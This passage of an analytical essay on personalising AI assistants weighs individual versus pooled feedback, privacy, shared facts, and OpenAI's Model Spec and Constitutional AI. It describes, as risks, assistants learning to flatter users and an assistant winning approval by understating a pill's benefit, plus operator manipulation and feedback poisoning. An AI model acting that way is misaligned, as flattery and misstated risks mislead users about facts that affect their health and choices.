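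Personal assistants would not give minorities more say over anything a developer decides for everybody, such as which words a shared model treats as offensive. They could even give minorities less say. If dissatisfied users fix their own assistants and stop complaining about the shared one, the remaining feedback will come mostly from people who already like it. A developer who offers personal assistants still needs to recruit minorities to give feedback on the shared model.

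The third argument is that an average may suit nobody. If half of users want one sentence and half want five, a three-sentence summary could disappoint them all. This is plausible, but the best available test, PRISM-X, gives it little support. People rated the personal model barely higher than the pooled one, even though two of the four conversations were about values and controversial issues. Short answers and scarce data may have hidden larger benefits, but for now autonomy is a better reason to fit models to individuals than any measured failure of the average.

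### Objections to learning from each person

An assistant that learns from its user's approval may learn to agree with everything the user says. Training on each user's feedback separately can't be the whole cause, since the pooled model in PRISM-X also became more flattering. The underlying problem is that approval covers both the style and the content of an answer. A developer could let approval change only the style, so that praise for a short answer makes later answers shorter but praise for a false one has no effect. This requires knowing what the user was praising, which is often clear from a critique but not from a thumbs-up.

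A developer can also reduce flattery for everyone, whatever individual users reward. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, lists a change from 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, some of whom probably enjoyed the flattery.

Another worry is that users will hear only their own opinions. An assistant that has learned what Ines thinks about public spending might stop telling her why others disagree, and Sorensen and colleagues cite work suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. But a shared model can also narrow people's views, by giving everyone the same slant. Sorensen and colleagues also cite evidence that many models lean towards the perspectives of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. A personal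 assistant could be casual and opinionated, as Ines likes, and still add a sentence on the main opposing argument. The developer would have to prevent her feedback from removing that sentence, though, because she might well ask the assistant to drop it.

Privacy is a bigger problem for values than for taste. A leaked note that Ruth likes short summaries would hardly embarrass her, but an assistant that adapts to her values needs to know personal details such as her religion and politics. One solution is for the assistant to remember tastes permanently and let users state their values when a request calls for them. Users would have to repeat themselves, but the survey by Kirk and colleagues suggests that many would prefer being asked to being profiled.

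Knowledge of a person also makes manipulation easier. An assistant that knows which arguments move Owen can explain things to him well, but its operator could use the same knowledge to sell him something or change his vote. OpenAI committed in the 2025 Spec not to allow the use of its models for targeted manipulation. That commitment protects users only if the company keeps it, so users should also be able to read and delete what an assistant has learned about them. On the other hand, keeping each person's feedback separate protects other users, because a hostile user can then corrupt only their own assistant, whereas pooled feedback could let them affect everyone's.

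Finally, people need some things in common. Ruth and Owen could not discuss the library's decision if their assistants gave them different dates for the vote, but summaries of different lengths would not get in their way. This is a strong objection to tailoring facts or rules about harming others to each person, but a very weak objection to tailoring answers to personal taste.

### Taste, facts and limits

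That suggests a common compromise, in which a model learns taste from the individual, settles facts by evidence and observes limits that people set collectively. "Too long, and the date is wrong" is easier to handle this way than some other feedback, because Ruth can decide the length, the date can be checked against the notice, and no collective limit is needed.

Even brevity affects which facts a reader gets. A one-sentence summary has room for the vote and perhaps the saving, but probably not for the residents who objected. Evidence can show that the summary is accurate, but not whether it should have mentioned the objections. If Ruth keeps rejecting summaries that mention them, her assistant can't tell whether she dislikes the length or the criticism of the board unless she gives a reason.

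Medical advice mixes taste and fact more thoroughly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daily pill lowers a user's risk of a heart attack over ten years by $p = 0.03$, or three percentage points. Let $v$ be how much the user cares about avoiding a heart attack, and $c$ how much they mind taking a pill every day. The pill is worth taking, for this user, if

$$p\,v > c$$

With $v = 100$ and $c = 2$, the left side is 3, so the pill is worthwhile. Someone who hates taking medicine might have $c = 4$ and could reasonably decline. The assistant should learn $v$ and $c$ from the user, because nobody else can supply them, and take $p$ from medical research.

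Suppose a user approves only of answers that advise against the pill. The assistant could earn that approval by raising $c$ to 4, or by telling the user that $p$ is only 0.01, which makes the left side 1. Both changes lead to the same advice and the same approval. *Whose Alignment?* gives some reason to take this seriously, since its results show similar decisions coming from different processes. A developer would have to check the risk figure the assistant quotes as well as its advice.

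A written critique can show which number is in dispute. "I don't want to take something every day" is about $c$, and the assistant should remember it, while "Those pills don't work" is about $p$, and the assistant should answer it with evidence. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe related changes to the Model Spec, including examples added in October 2025 in which the model acknowledges a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

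A user who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons may fully understand the danger. An assistant should respect the refusal and discuss alternatives, but still state the risks of refusing plainly. If the patient is the user's child, the user's values alone don't settle the matter, and other people have a legitimate interest in limiting what the user can decide.

Limits set collectively can also conflict with evidence. Coyne considers whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne would let representative annotators decide whether the model takes a stance, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A majority could then vote for the model to withhold an established fact. It seems safer to let the public decide when a model should volunteer political opinions, but to have the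 model answer direct factual questions whatever the public prefers.

Offensive language can be a matter of taste or of limits, depending on who will read it. A user who wants uncensored song lyrics for private reading is the only person affected. If the user asks the assistant to put those words in a letter to a neighbour, the neighbour's standards matter too.

### How developers draw the lines

The 2025 Spec ranked instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody could override, came first, followed by OpenAI's system rules, instructions from developers who build products on its models, users' instructions, and guidelines. Even hints, such as a user's history, could override a guideline. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation was allowed to override only guidelines. Ruth's habit of asking for less could therefore shorten her answers, but her feedback could not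 remove a safety rule. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to apply the same restriction but did not require it.

OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the chain of command and adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

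The revision also drops most of the detailed guidance on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences, citing OpenAI's list of changes. So OpenAI is giving users more control over the area that Coyne thought designers had the best claim to keep. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI as admitting that the models in use don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

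Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Personalisation is difficult in cases like the pill, where the same request could come from either a user's taste or a user's mistake.

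For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they didn't. In Coyne's terms, the respondents provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority, since OpenAI chose what to change.

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people measures overall opinion well. If they split evenly on a rule, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. But if they came in equal numbers from 20 countries, each country would have only 50 people and a standard error of about 7 points. The survey could easily show broad agreement on a rule that one country or religious minority strongly opposes.

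Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed Constitutional AI, which uses written principles in place of many individual human judgements. People choose the principles, and a language model applies them to outputs. In Coyne's analysis, the principles extend the judgement of the people who chose them, while how the model interprets a word like "harmful" comes from its initial training text. The method keeps annotators' quirks out of the judgements the model makes, but any quirk of the people who chose the principles affects every one of them.

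In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative, rather than the developer, writes the principles. That could give the public real authority, provided the developer agrees beforehand to train on principles it would not have chosen.
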